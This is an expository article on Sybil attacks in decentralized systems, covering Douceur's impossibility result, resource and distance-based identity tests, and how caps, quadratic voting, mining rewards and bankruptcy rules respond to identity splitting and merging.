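# Sybil attacks and the failure of per-identity limits in decentralized systems

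## What a Sybil attack is and what per-identity limits assume

In a Sybil attack, one participant uses many identities in a system that counts or limits identities. Examples include a person voting five times in an online poll under five names and a company opening a thousand accounts to collect a thousand free trials. The attack matters wherever a rule gives each participant a fixed share of something, because a participant with ten names receives ten shares. The practice is older than its name. Levine, Shields and Margolin, in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, list rigged internet polls, spammers with many free email accounts, and multiple voting in ordinary elections.

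The name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book by Flora Rheta Schreiber about the treatment of a woman with what psychiatrists then called multiple personality disorder. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name, which replaced the older term "pseudospoofing" after Douceur used it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper's main result is a proof that, under realistic conditions, a large network cannot rule out such attacks unless a central authority vouches for its participants.

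### Entities and identities

An entity is a person, organization or program that makes its own decisions, however many names it uses. An identity is what a system recognizes as one participant, such as an account, a wallet or a name in a shareholder register. Douceur needed both terms because a computer on a network has no physical contact with the others. It sorts the messages it receives by sender, but the "sender" is only a label that stays the same across messages.

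A Sybil identity is an extra identity run by an entity that already has one. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) formalizes this with a function $\pi: N \to P$ that maps each identity in the set $N$ to its owner in the set of entities $P$. If everyone is honest, $\pi$ is one-to-one. In a Sybil attack, at least two different identities $i$ and $j$ have the same owner, so $\pi(i) = \pi(j)$. The paper counts all of that owner's identities as Sybils, so a person with 100 accounts has 100 Sybils, not just the 99 extras. A system's operator can list the identities in $N$ but usually can't look up who owns them.

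Having two identities is often innocent. Many people keep separate email addresses for work and personal use, which does no harm unless someone gives out votes or money per address.

### Decentralized systems, keys and hashes

A decentralized system has no single organization that admits participants and keeps the records. File-sharing networks are the oldest familiar example. In BitTorrent, software cuts a large file into pieces that users trade with one another, according to *Survey of Sybil Attacks in Social Networks* (2015). A user who poses as several can collect more than one user's share of the pieces. The storage network IPFS relies on its members' computers, called peers, to keep the index of who holds which file. It has no central authority, and nothing ties a peer's identifier to a particular person or device, according to *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in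 IPFS DHT* (de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat, 2025). One entity that runs enough well-placed peers can therefore make a file look unavailable to everyone else.

Blockchains apply the same idea to money. Nakamoto announced Bitcoin in a message titled *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, which listed among its main properties "No mint or other trusted parties" and that participants can be anonymous. Understanding how that works requires three technical terms, which *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) explains for lay readers.

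A hash is a short string of fixed length that a function computes from data of any size. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the input yields a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to its input or find two inputs that produce the same hash.

A public key is one half of a mathematically linked pair. Its owner signs messages with the other half, the private key, and keeps that half secret. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public key.

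A blockchain is a ledger of signed transactions, copied across many computers. The transactions are grouped into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry visibly breaks the chain. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on the next block. An address serves as an account number, and the user's software typically derives it by hashing a public key.

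No office issues these keys. Yaga and colleagues note that on a blockchain open to all, a user can generate as many key pairs, and so as many addresses, as they want. Even with sound cryptography, a valid signature proves only that today's message comes from the holder of the same key as yesterday's. It is no evidence that two keys have different holders, which a per-identity limit assumes. Douceur observed that research on electronic identity had mostly focused on making identities persistent and unforgeable, and had neglected whether they were distinct.

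Even when a single website runs an open online vote, nobody holds an electoral roll. The software counts accounts or IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), and people have rigged such polls by voting from several addresses.

### Four limits and their common assumption

A per-identity limit is a rule that gives each identity a fixed maximum or an equal share. It comes in four main forms.

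A quota caps how much of a resource each identity may use, and a rate limit caps how much it may use per minute or per day. Both are meant to keep a shared service usable. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes the danger for services open to AI agents, which are programs that act on their own for a user. One party can create many agents that together exhaust the storage or bandwidth and shut out everyone else.

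An equal vote gives each identity one vote, so that every member has the same say whatever their wealth. Some networks also use equal votes to make computation more reliable. They give the same calculation to several volunteers' machines and accept the majority answer, on the theory that independent machines will rarely make the same mistake. Both kinds of vote fail if one entity controls most of the identities or machines that vote.

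A matching fund adds a sponsor's money to donations from individuals. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) describes New York City's scheme for local election campaigns, in which the city added six dollars for each of the first $175 a donor gave. Such schemes strengthen small donors, attract a wider range of them, and let donors influence where the sponsor's money goes. The ceiling limits how much public money any one donor can direct, but a donor can get around it by giving under several names. A donor who gives $1,750 in one name brings in $1,050 of public money, while the same sum split equally among ten names brings in $10,500.

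A voting cap limits how many votes one holder may cast, however many shares or tokens (units of a digital currency or asset) the holder owns. If a company gives one vote per share up to ten votes, someone with 1,000 shares casts ten votes, the same as someone with ten shares. The cap gives small holders some protection against being outvoted, and the company can still accept money from large investors.

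Designers intend per-identity limits to apply to people, but software enforces them on identities. The link between the two is the assumption that each entity controls exactly one identity, which Levine and colleagues say many distributed applications and everyday services rely on. Buterin and colleagues make the same assumption explicit in their model, where the organizers can verifiably tell citizens apart.

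When the assumption fails, a per-identity limit can offer no protection even if every identity obeys it. If each identity may have at most $L$, an entity with $m$ identities may have $mL$. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together, similarly limits the influence an attacker gains from $m$ Sybil identities to an amount proportional to $m \cdot w_{\min}$, where $w_{\min}$ is a small minimum weight. But according to the paper, creating a new agent identity takes almost no resources, so $m$ can grow until the attacker outweighs well-established contributors.

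### One hundred accounts

If a service gives each account 100 free requests a month and charges one cent for each additional request, a user who needs 10,000 requests in a month pays $99 with one account, for the 9,900 requests beyond the free limit. By splitting the requests across 100 accounts, the user pays nothing for them.

Whether the user opens extra accounts depends on the identity cost, which is what an entity gives up to obtain and keep one more accepted identity. It includes any fee, the phone number the service asks for, the time spent on the form and the risk that the operator closes the account. Each extra account saves one dollar in requests. If the identity cost is ten cents, the 99 extra accounts cost $9.90 and the user saves $89.10. If it is five dollars, they cost $495, and buying the requests for $99 is cheaper. In general, when an account carries $q$ free requests worth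 $v$ each, splitting requests across accounts is worthwhile as long as the identity cost is below $qv$.

If an account saves its holder a dollar a month, the holder recovers a one-time fee of five dollars after five months, but never recovers a fee of five dollars charged every month. Levine and colleagues report, citing their own earlier work, that a recurring fee per identity discourages successful attacks more effectively than a one-time fee.

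*Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) studies communities whose members pay each other for services in an internal currency. It finds that if extra identities are free, a member's best strategy is to create as many as possible, whatever the others do. As more members do this, those with a single identity get less and have more reason to create others. The same could happen in the request service. If the operator halves the free quota to cope with the load, a user who needs only 100 requests would no longer have enough, and the obvious remedy would be to open a second account.

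Charging everyone five dollars per identity would stop the splitting in this example, but honest users would also have to pay for a service that was free. Designers want a system in which one identity is fairly easy to get and many are fairly hard to get, as Buterin put it in *On Collusion* (2019). A flat fee cannot achieve this because it is the same for a person's first account and for the hundredth.

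### Impersonation

Impersonation is the use of someone else's identity, for instance with a stolen password. A Sybil attacker uses many accounts with valid credentials, none of them stolen, so there is no victim to notice an odd login and complain. Digital signatures are a good defense against impersonation as long as private keys stay private, but they don't stop one person from generating fifty keys and signing correctly with each. Levine and colleagues also mention the reverse case, in which friends share one password to avoid paying twice, so that several entities use one identity.

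Recent writing on AI agents does not always distinguish Sybil attacks from the impersonation or hijacking of existing agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* classes both Sybil swarms and the impersonation of a registered agent as "spoofing". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the term Sybil attack both to an agent that registers itself several times and to one that compromises other agents and makes them act on its behalf. The wider usage has some basis, since in both cases one entity decides for many identities and any count of them is misleading. But the remedies differ, because a hijacked agent has a rightful owner who can take it back, and stricter registration would not have prevented the hijacking.

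### Collusion, and why it can look the same

Collusion involves real, separate entities that act together at the expense of the other participants. Buterin and colleagues contrast it with what they call fraud, in which a single citizen poses as many. They point out that colluders can gain by defecting from one another, which can't happen when one entity controls all the identities. For example, a matching fund's payout might grow with the square of the number of contributors. If 100 colluders contribute $1,000 each, collect $1,000,000 and share it equally, each makes a profit of $9,000. If one of them secretly contributes nothing, the payout falls to $980,100 and each share to $9,801, but the defector keeps the $1,000 and ends up $801 better off than by contributing. Every member has the same incentive to defect, so the ring tends to break up unless someone can monitor the payments and punish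 defectors.

A Sybil attacker does not have to recruit anyone. According to *AI Identity* (2026), human collusion requires finding willing participants, while a Sybil attack by AI agents requires only enough computing power.

These differences in what happens behind the identities may not appear in the messages that reach the system. Buterin imagines a mechanism in which an author earns one dollar each time a supporter takes an action that requires little effort. An attacker could run 10,000 sockpuppets (fake accounts that pass for other people) and have them all support the attacker's own account. Or the attacker could pay 10,000 real users one cent each to do it, spending $100 to collect $10,000. Either way, the mechanism records 10,000 accounts, each taking a permitted action in favor of the same recipient.

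Under quadratic voting, two colluding voters can gain the same advantage as a voter who splits tokens between two wallets. A voter who puts $x$ tokens on a project adds $\sqrt{x}$ to its score. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a grant program of the blockchain network Optimism in which voters cannot split their tokens among wallets, and shows that two colluding voters can still multiply their power by $\sqrt{2}$. Suppose each has 100 tokens, and one cares only about project p and the other only about project q. Voting alone, the first adds $\sqrt{100} = 10$ to the score of p. If they agree to put 50 tokens each on both projects, p receives $\sqrt{50} + \sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$, and so does q. A single voter who managed to split 100 tokens between two wallets and put both on p would also add 14.1, because the tally for p would contain the same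 two ballots of 50 tokens.

Two strangers who happen to like both projects equally can also leave those entries. In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Buterin argues more generally that, at least in milder cases, one cannot tell from an action alone whether it is part of a collusive scheme, because people acting on their own often do the same things. The explanations differ in who controls the keys and who has paid whom, and a ballot records neither. An investigator may find evidence outside the vote, such as shared devices or payments between wallets.

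Some arrangements fall between the two categories. One example is a nominee, who holds an account or asset in their own name for another person who controls it. Suppose a student registers truthfully for a vote and then sells the password. The student is a real person and would pass any check of their papers, but the buyer now controls two identities. If the student instead keeps the password and votes as instructed for a fee, that is collusion, with the same effect on the result. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) describes automated schemes for buying votes on a blockchain that work regardless of identity controls. Giving every person exactly one identity would therefore eliminate Sybil identities, but people could still buy and sell votes.

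## Why a system without a registrar cannot count its participants

Someone has to issue identities for every person to have exactly one. A registrar checks who the applicants are and enters each of them once, as an electoral office does for voters. Douceur concluded that the participants in a large network cannot do this among themselves.

### Douceur's model

Douceur's network consists of entities, each connected by its own link to a shared "cloud" that delivers every message to every entity. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty entities may do anything their resources allow, including presenting many identities. A correct entity, which Douceur calls the local entity, must decide which identities to accept. Ideally, it would accept every legitimate identity and no Sybil identities.

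This network favors honest participants more than the real internet does. Messages always arrive within a fixed time, and nobody can block or flood connections or break the cryptography. Douceur chose these conditions because an attack that works under them will also work under worse ones.

Without a trusted agency, a participant can learn about the others only from its own tests or from what other participants report.

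### Testing identities directly

Without a registrar, a system can confirm that two identities belong to different entities only by having them do something that a single entity could not do alone. The test must therefore consume a limited resource, and Douceur describes tests that use communication, storage and computation.

To test communication, the local entity broadcasts a request for identities and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short time, which limits how many an entity with a slow connection can send. To test storage, it sends each identity a large block of unique, incompressible data, keeps a few small excerpts, and later asks for them back. To test computation, it sends each identity a random number $y$ and sets a time limit for finding two strings $x$ and $z$ such that the hash of $x$, $y$ and $z$ joined together ends in $n$ zero bits. The only way to find them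 is trial and error, and each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. With $n = 20$, finding a solution takes about a million attempts on average, but checking it takes one hash.

Any such test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If the weakest computer needs a minute to solve a puzzle, the local entity has to allow a minute, and a machine 50 times as fast can solve 50 puzzles in that time and get 50 identities accepted. In general, an entity with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest participant can present $\rho$ identities. Harder puzzles make this worse. If the local entity doubles the work and keeps the time limit, the fast machine still gets 25 identities and the weakest computer gets none.

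Even this ceiling holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If the local entity tests newcomers as they arrive, the weakest computer can solve one puzzle a minute, each time under a new name. It will hold 1,440 accepted identities after a day and can keep adding more. This is a problem for any network that people can join at any time.

Storage is the exception because a disk has to go on holding the data, while a processor is free again as soon as it has solved a puzzle. The local entity can keep asking for new excerpts of the data and drop any identity that fails to produce them. If each identity must hold 500 gigabytes, an attacker with a one-terabyte disk can maintain only two identities, however slowly it collected them. The test also fills most of an honest participant's disk, so Douceur suggests making the data useful. The local entity could send out its own files, encrypted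 with a different key for each identity so that no two copies match.

### Relying on other participants' tests

Testing every identity directly is a lot of work in a large network, so the local entity might instead accept an identity once $q$ identities it has already accepted vouch for it.

If $q$, the number of accepted identities that must vouch for a new one, is five, then five faulty entities with ordinary computers can each get one identity accepted and together vouch for as many invented ones as they like. Douceur shows that a smaller group can do the same if its combined resources equal those of $q$ minimal machines plus one more for each member, so the resources of seven minimal machines are enough for two faulty entities. The extra machine per member allows for capacity left over on each computer that is too small to support another identity. For example, two computers each 2.9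 times as powerful as a minimal machine have the combined resources of 5.8, but each can present only two identities, which leaves them one short of five.

Vouching can also fail when every voucher is honest. Suppose 1,000 correct entities test newcomers at times they each choose, and the local entity requires ten vouchers. A single faulty entity with minimal resources can divide the 1,000 into 100 groups of ten and present a different identity to each group in turn, passing one group's tests before moving to the next. Each of its 100 identities then has ten honest vouchers, so the local entity accepts them all. In general, if $C$ is the set of correct entities and $q$ is the number of vouchers required, the faulty entity can present $g = \lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$ identities (rounded down). Raising $q$ to 50 would cut the number of identities to 20, but every honest newcomer would then need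 50 vouchers.

The remedy is for all the testers to test at once, so a newcomer must answer many of them at the same time. Puzzles allow this because one solution can satisfy every tester. An entity that receives $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_m$ from $m$ testers can search for a single $w$ such that the hash of $0, y_1, \dots, y_m, w$ joined together ends in $n$ zero bits. For each tester, the part before its own number serves as $x$ and the part after it serves as $z$. An attacker could use the same method to answer for several Sybil identities, but the tester would notice that their solutions form the same string. Storage is the resource best suited to continuous testing, but it is probably a poor basis for vouching, because space that holds one tester's data can't also hold another's.

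### What this does to fault tolerance

Networks often count participants to provide redundancy, for instance by keeping copies of a file on several computers in case some are faulty. Douceur concludes that if each faulty entity can present $g$ identities, a system that tolerates a fraction $\varphi$ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction $\varphi/g$ of faulty entities. With $\varphi = 1/3$ and $g = 10$, the system tolerates only one faulty entity in 30, or 33 out of 1,000.

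The formula slightly underestimates how many faulty entities the system can tolerate, because Sybil identities also increase the total number of identities. The 33 faulty entities would hold 330 of 1,297 identities, about a quarter, and 48 would be needed to pass one third. Both numbers are far below the 333 faulty entities that the system could tolerate if every entity had one identity.

Keeping $g$ small requires participants with nearly equal resources, tests run simultaneously across the whole system, and more vouchers per newcomer than there are faulty entities. Douceur thought that no large network could meet these conditions, but this is a judgment about real networks that the lemmas don't prove. A dozen identical machines on a fixed schedule might well meet them.

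### Strangers, cables and extra names

Douceur's participants begin as strangers, so the trouble could come from not knowing who is taking part or from the use of several identities. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) separates these two problems. It studies Byzantine agreement, in which every player starts with a 0 or a 1. All honest players must settle on the same value, and if everyone started with the same value, it must be that one.

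Their proof compares three situations. Suppose there are 100 players, at most two of them faulty, and anyone may use any number of identities.

1. Everyone starts with 0, but one faulty player pretends to be 99 players who started with 1. The 99 honest players must settle on 0.
2. One honest player, Ann, again starts with 0, but the other 98 honest players start with 1. The faulty player now simulates 98 players with 0 and one with 1. Ann sees the same messages as before, from 99 identities of each kind, so she settles on 0. Honest players must agree, so the other 98 settle on 0 too.
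3. Everyone starts with 1, but Ann is now faulty as well and behaves as if she had started with 0. The other 98 see exactly what they saw in the second situation and settle on 0, although the rules require 1.

No procedure can get all three right. The proof holds even if everyone knows the full list of players and all of them are always online, but it fails if each player has only one identity. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden note that Khanchandani and Wattenhofer showed agreement is then possible even among an unknown number of players, as long as messages arrive on time and fewer than a third of the players are faulty. The impossibility therefore depends on players having unlimited extra identities, not on the membership being unknown.

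The argument assumes that one player can do the work of 99. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden conclude that a protocol open to all must tie influence to something scarce. Bitcoin ties it to computing power, and *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that the participants' identities are irrelevant to Bitcoin's protocol.

Douceur's model also excludes direct physical links between participants. A cable to a particular machine identifies that machine, so whoever installed the cable acts as a kind of registrar. For example, an office manager who has wired 20 computers to 20 sockets can count them without using puzzles.

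### Hidden registrars

Some systems that appear to have no registrar rely on one that somebody else runs. Douceur's example is CFS, a cooperative storage system that identifies each computer partly by a hash of its IP address. CFS had no registrar of its own, but its users couldn't make up addresses at will, because a central body, ICANN, ultimately allocates them. Another system, EMBASSY, relied on cryptographic keys built into devices, and therefore on the company behind them.

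An organization that serves as a hidden registrar may change its rules for its own reasons. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature of IPv6, the newer standard for internet addresses, would remove much of the central allocation that CFS assumed.

The anonymity network Tor passes its users' traffic through servers called relays. It limits the number of relays at each IPv4 address so that an attacker needs many addresses. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to four and then to eight because IPv4 addresses were scarce. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on an attacker who wants to run a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for Tor's hidden websites. There were 2,814 such relays before the change, so the attacker must add 938. That takes 469 addresses at two relays per address, but only 118 at eight.

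The saving depends on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a relay. If an address costs $K$ and running a relay costs $c$, then $g$ relays at up to $k$ per address cost $K\lceil g/k \rceil + gc$, where the brackets mean rounding up. If an address costs five times as much as running a relay, the total falls by 53%, from 3,283 to 1,528 times the cost of running one relay. Across the price ratios that Maleki and colleagues considered, the drop is between 8% and 72%. They found no documented figure for the true ratio, and their calculation does not show that anyone exploited the change. The network had also grown to about 3,921 of these relays by late July 2023, but at the same five-to-one ratio, an attack on the larger network would still have cost 35% less than an attack before the change.

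### Using distance to tell identities apart

In *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, Bazzi and Konjevod reply to Douceur by adding computers' physical locations and the time messages take to travel, which his model leaves out. A computer can appear farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but it can't appear closer, because each question contains a random number that the answer must repeat, and the computer can't repeat that number before receiving it.

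Suppose two honest computers, A and B, are 1,000 kilometers apart, and the only attacker is 200 kilometers from A. The attacker is then at least 800 kilometers from B, so none of its identities can pass as being within 500 kilometers of B. A user who stores a file with ten identities provably within 500 kilometers of A, and ten more provably within 500 kilometers of B, knows that at least ten different computers hold it. The user can't tell which ten, but for redundancy that doesn't matter. Bazzi and Konjevod call this a group-distinctness test.

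The method can verify a location on a plane with three honest reference computers, called beacons. Moving in any direction from a point inside the triangle they form leads away from at least one beacon, so an attacker who claims a false position inside the triangle would have to answer at least one beacon faster than a signal can travel. But three colluding machines, one close to each beacon, may be able to fake any position in the triangle. Bazzi and Konjevod give a protocol that two colluding machines cannot fool. If the beacons can also limit how far their broadcasts reach, $k$ colluding machines can fake at most $k^2$ positions. Tolerating $f$ faulty beacons on a plane takes at least $3 + 2f$ beacons in a suitable arrangement, so tolerating two takes at least seven.

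Under these assumptions, Douceur's result about uncoordinated testing no longer holds. Accepted participants can vouch for newcomers at different times because the attacker's computer stays in one place, and unlimited computing power doesn't help the attacker. Bazzi and Konjevod suggest choosing the first beacons through Douceur's resource tests or having a central authority certify them, but the second option brings back a registrar.

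The method also relies on delays reflecting distance, but congestion and roundabout routes distort them. In *VerLoc*, Kohls and Diaz (2021) tested the method on Nym, an anonymity network with thousands of computers, and located them with a median error of 60 kilometers. In their simulations, attackers had to control more than 30% of the computers to get false locations accepted. The *BFT-PoLoc* protocol (2024) locates computers to within 100 kilometers over much of the area it covers. That is enough to tell a computer in Madrid from one in Paris, but two neighbors on the same local network will look like one participant.

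The opposite error, counting one entity as many, is more serious for a per-identity limit. A company that rents servers in 50 cities has 50 genuine locations but controls them all. Checking distance stops one computer from posing as many, so each extra identity costs as much as a server somewhere else. The threshold that Kohls and Diaz found is a share of the computers in the network, so an attacker who can add computers freely will eventually pass it unless something other than distance limits how many one entity may register.

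## Which allocation rules reward splitting and which reward merging

A system without a registrar cannot count entities, so its designer might look for an allocation rule under which the count makes no difference. Algebra shows which rules have this property.

Let $w(x)$ be the votes or money one identity receives for holding $x$ units of a resource, such as shares, tokens or computing power. Assume for now that extra identities are free and that what one identity receives does not depend on what the others hold.

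### Two inequalities

An entity with $x+y$ units can keep them under one name and receive $w(x+y)$, or divide them between two names and receive $w(x)+w(y)$. Splitting therefore never pays if and only if, for all holdings $x$ and $y$,

$$w(x+y) \ge w(x)+w(y).$$

The same condition covers splits into more than two parts, because an entity can make any split one cut at a time, and no cut raises the total. A rule that satisfies the condition is splitting-proof. If instead $w(x+y) \le w(x)+w(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$, merging never raises the total, and the rule is merging-proof.

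If $w(0)=0$, a rule whose graph bends upward is splitting-proof, and one whose graph bends downward is merging-proof. Some rules whose graphs do neither still satisfy one of the inequalities. If a company gives one vote for each full block of ten shares, splitting never helps, because it can't create more full blocks. Merging can help, since two holders with five shares each have no votes separately but one vote together. If the company rounds up instead, a holder of ten shares gets one vote under one name but ten votes by splitting the shares among ten names.

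A rule that is both splitting-proof and merging-proof must satisfy $w(x+y) = w(x)+w(y)$. If $a = w(1)$, then adding up $n$ single units gives $w(n)=an$, and cutting one unit into $q$ equal parts gives $w(1/q)=a/q$, so $w(p/q)=ap/q$ for every fraction. If the rule never gives a negative amount, a larger holding never receives less than a smaller one, because $w(x+y)=w(x)+w(y)\ge w(x)$. If $x$ is irrational, like $\sqrt{2}$, then $w(x)$ lies between the values of $w$ at fractions below and above $x$, and both values approach $ax$ as the fractions approach $x$. So $w(x)=ax$ for every $x$, which is the proportional rule.

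Any other non-negative rule rewards splitting or merging for at least some holdings. A rule that favors small holders, for example, rewards splitting. If one unit earns more than a hundredth of what 100 units earn, a holder of 100 units earns more by dividing them among 100 names.

### A holder of 100 units

The table shows the total a holder of 100 units receives after dividing them equally among 1, 4, 25 or 100 identities. The last rule, which allocates in proportion to the square of the holding, is there for contrast.

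| Rule | 1 identity | 4 identities | 25 identities | 100 identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 units, $\min(x,10)$ | 10 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root, $\sqrt{x}$ | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Proportional, $x$ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square, $x^2/100$ | 100 | 25 | 4 | 1 |

A holder of 100 units can escape the cap completely with ten identities, and further ones add nothing. Under the square-root rule, which quadratic voting uses, each additional split increases the total. Dividing the holding equally among $n$ identities yields $10\sqrt{n}$, so 400 identities with a quarter of a unit each would receive 200, twice as much as under the proportional rule. Only a minimum holding or a cost per identity limits this gain.

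The square rule has the opposite fault because it rewards merging. Ten people with ten units each receive a total of 10, but they would receive 100 if they pooled their units under one name.

### What an identity cost does to a cap

As with the free requests, an extra identity is worth creating if it brings in more than its cost $k$. Under a cap of $c$ units per identity, each extra identity allows $c$ more units, so getting around the cap costs about $k/c$ for every unit above $c$. For a large holder, the cap works as a surcharge. It limits the holder only if $k/c$ exceeds $v$, the value to the holder of each counted unit.

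Suppose a program pays $2 for each token deposited, up to ten tokens per account, and an investor has 100 tokens. One account earns $20. Each extra account costs $5, or 50 cents for each of the ten tokens it holds. Nine extra accounts cost $45 and earn another $180, so the investor ends up with $155. Without the cap, the investor would have earned $200 from a single account. The cap costs the investor $45 but doesn't limit how many tokens earn money.

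If an extra account costs $25, it adds $2.50 to the cost of each token bought through it, which is more than the investor earns per token. The investor therefore keeps one account and earns $20, so the cap limits how much they buy.

The surcharge is approximate because the last account may be partly empty. With 103 tokens, an eleventh account would earn only $6, so it is worth creating if an identity costs $5 but not if it costs $7. The surcharge also shrinks if one phone number verifies several accounts, as in the data that Maleki and colleagues use.

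A lower cap makes evasion more expensive. If each account costs $5, lowering the cap from ten tokens to two raises the account cost per token from 50 cents to $2.50, which makes splitting unprofitable. But it also limits everyone's earnings to $4, including those of honest participants with ten tokens, who were unaffected by the higher cap.

An identity cost also limits splitting under the square-root rule, but it doesn't restore the allocation the designer wanted. A holder who splits $x$ units equally among $n$ identities is left with $v\sqrt{nx}-kn$, where $v$ is now the value of one vote and $k$ is the cost of an identity. This is largest at $n = v^2x/(4k^2)$, so for anyone large enough to split, votes are proportional to holdings, and the holder also pays for the identities. If a vote is worth $1 and an identity costs $1, a holder of 100 units uses 25 identities and gets 50 votes, and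 a holder of 400 units uses 100 identities and gets 200 votes. The larger holder gets four times as many votes, although the rule was meant to give only twice as many.

### Dividing a fixed reward

Many systems divide a fixed sum, so what one participant gains, the others lose. Bitcoin, for example, pays a set reward for each new block. Participants called miners compete for it by running computers that search for a solution to a hash puzzle, and the first to find one adds the block and takes the whole reward. A miner with 3% of the computing power wins about 3% of the time.

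Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked whether any other division would do as well. In their model, a rule takes the miners' hash rates (how many guesses each makes per second) as whole numbers $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and assigns each miner an expected reward, which may not be negative. They impose four axioms:

- **Symmetry:** rewards depend on the hash rates and not on the miners' names.
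- **Strong budget balance:** the expected rewards add up to exactly the one unit available.
- **Sybil-proofness:** a miner who divides its hash rate, or any part of it, among several identities receives no more in total than before.
- **Weak collusion-proofness:** if several miners merge and share the proceeds in proportion to their hash rates, at least one of them gains nothing.

The only rule that satisfies all four is the proportional one, which gives miner $i$ the share $h_i/\sum_j h_j$. To see why in a small case, suppose three miners have hash rates of 3, 1 and 1. If the large miner split into three, there would be five identical miners, and symmetry and budget balance would give each a fifth. So if the large miner received less than three fifths unsplit, it would gain by splitting. If it received more, three separate miners with a hash rate of 1 would gain by merging. The large miner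 must therefore receive exactly three fifths, which leaves a fifth for each of the others. The general proof repeats this argument for one large miner after another.

Leshno and Strack (2020) reached the same result from three axioms: miners are anonymous, have no incentive to consolidate, and have no incentive to assume several fake identities. Any protocol that satisfies all three must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin.

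A network based on hash puzzles doesn't have to pay miners in proportion to their computing power, even though their chance of solving a puzzle first is proportional to it. Chen and colleagues describe a protocol that collects many solutions to an easier puzzle, estimates each miner's hash rate from them, and pays by almost any formula. If it paid in proportion to the square root of hash rate, two miners with a hash rate of 4 would get half each, but one of them could get two thirds by splitting into four equal identities. If it paid in proportion to the square, miners with hash rates of 1, 1 and 2 would get a sixth, a sixth and two thirds, but the two small ones could merge and raise their combined share from a third to a half.

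More rules become possible if the protocol may withhold part of the reward. It can then pay out a fraction that depends on the total hash rate and divide that fraction proportionally. The fraction must not fall as the total rises, or a miner might gain by switching machines off. To show that these are the only possible rules, Chen and colleagues had to strengthen the last axiom so that no merger may benefit one member without hurting another. The weaker version also permits a rule that is proportional until one miner has more than half the hash rate, then pays that miner its usual share and everyone else nothing. With hash rates of 6, 2 and 2, the large miner gets 60% and the small ones get nothing. If all three merge, the large miner still gets 60% and the small ones get 20% each, so the large miner has no reason to oppose the merger or to propose it.

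All of this assumes that miners care only about their average reward. With one block every ten minutes, a miner with a millionth of the computing power would wait about 19 years on average for its first payment. Most people would prefer a small, steady income with the same average. Mining pools offer this by having their members search together and share the rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners are risk-averse in this sense and each block's reward goes to a single winner, no rule that pays anything can satisfy symmetry, Sybil-proofness and weak collusion-proofness within its budget. Suppose two equal miners each win with probability $q$. If the rule is Sybil-proof, they must win with probability at least $2q$ when they merge. Each then receives half the reward at least twice as often, which a risk-averse miner prefers. Leshno and Strack also derive an impossibility result for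 risk-averse miners.

The difficulty arises because the protocol allocates rewards by lottery. If it instead divided every block's reward among the miners in proportion to the number of solutions each found to the easier puzzle, each would receive a nearly certain amount. With fully certain payments, the proportional rule again satisfies all the axioms, whatever the miners' attitudes to risk.

### Claims on a bankrupt firm

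Economists had studied the same question for creditors. When a firm is worth less than it owes, a rule must divide its value among the creditors based on their claims. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) proved that the proportional rule is the only one under which creditors never gain by merging or splitting their claims. The proof requires only that payments are not negative and add up to the firm's value. Earlier theorems by O'Neill and Chun had also assumed symmetry, which follows from the other conditions. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) showed that when claims are fractions or whole numbers, it is enough to require that identical claimants never gain by merging or splitting.

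One well-known alternative works like a cap, paying each creditor the full claim or an amount $\lambda$, whichever is smaller, with $\lambda$ set so that the money just runs out. De Frutos shows that this rule is merging-proof but rewards splitting. A rule that deducts the same loss from every claim, without taking any award below zero, is splitting-proof but rewards merging.

A rule derived from the Talmud combines the two and can reward either splitting or merging. It equalizes payments when the firm is worth less than half of what it owes and equalizes losses when the firm is worth more, but no creditor's payment in the first case or loss in the second can exceed half the claim. Suppose the claims are 100, 200, 300 and 400. If the firm is worth 400, the largest creditor receives 125 under one name and 175 after splitting the claim in two. If the firm is worth 700, the two smallest creditors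 receive a total of about 167 separately and 200 if they merge.

De Frutos points out that not every manipulation is possible in practice. A bank can split a claim by transferring parts of it to subsidiaries. With income tax, a married couple may be able to merge by filing jointly, but a single taxpayer can't file as two. If a designer can rely on a registrar to prevent splitting, the rule only has to be merging-proof, so it can include caps.

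A registrar can stop people from inventing names, but they can still move holdings between real ones. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, give an example with the capped rule. Three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3 from a firm worth 6, and receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of its claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone receives 2. Without using a false name, the pair now has 4 instead of 3.5 and can share the gain.

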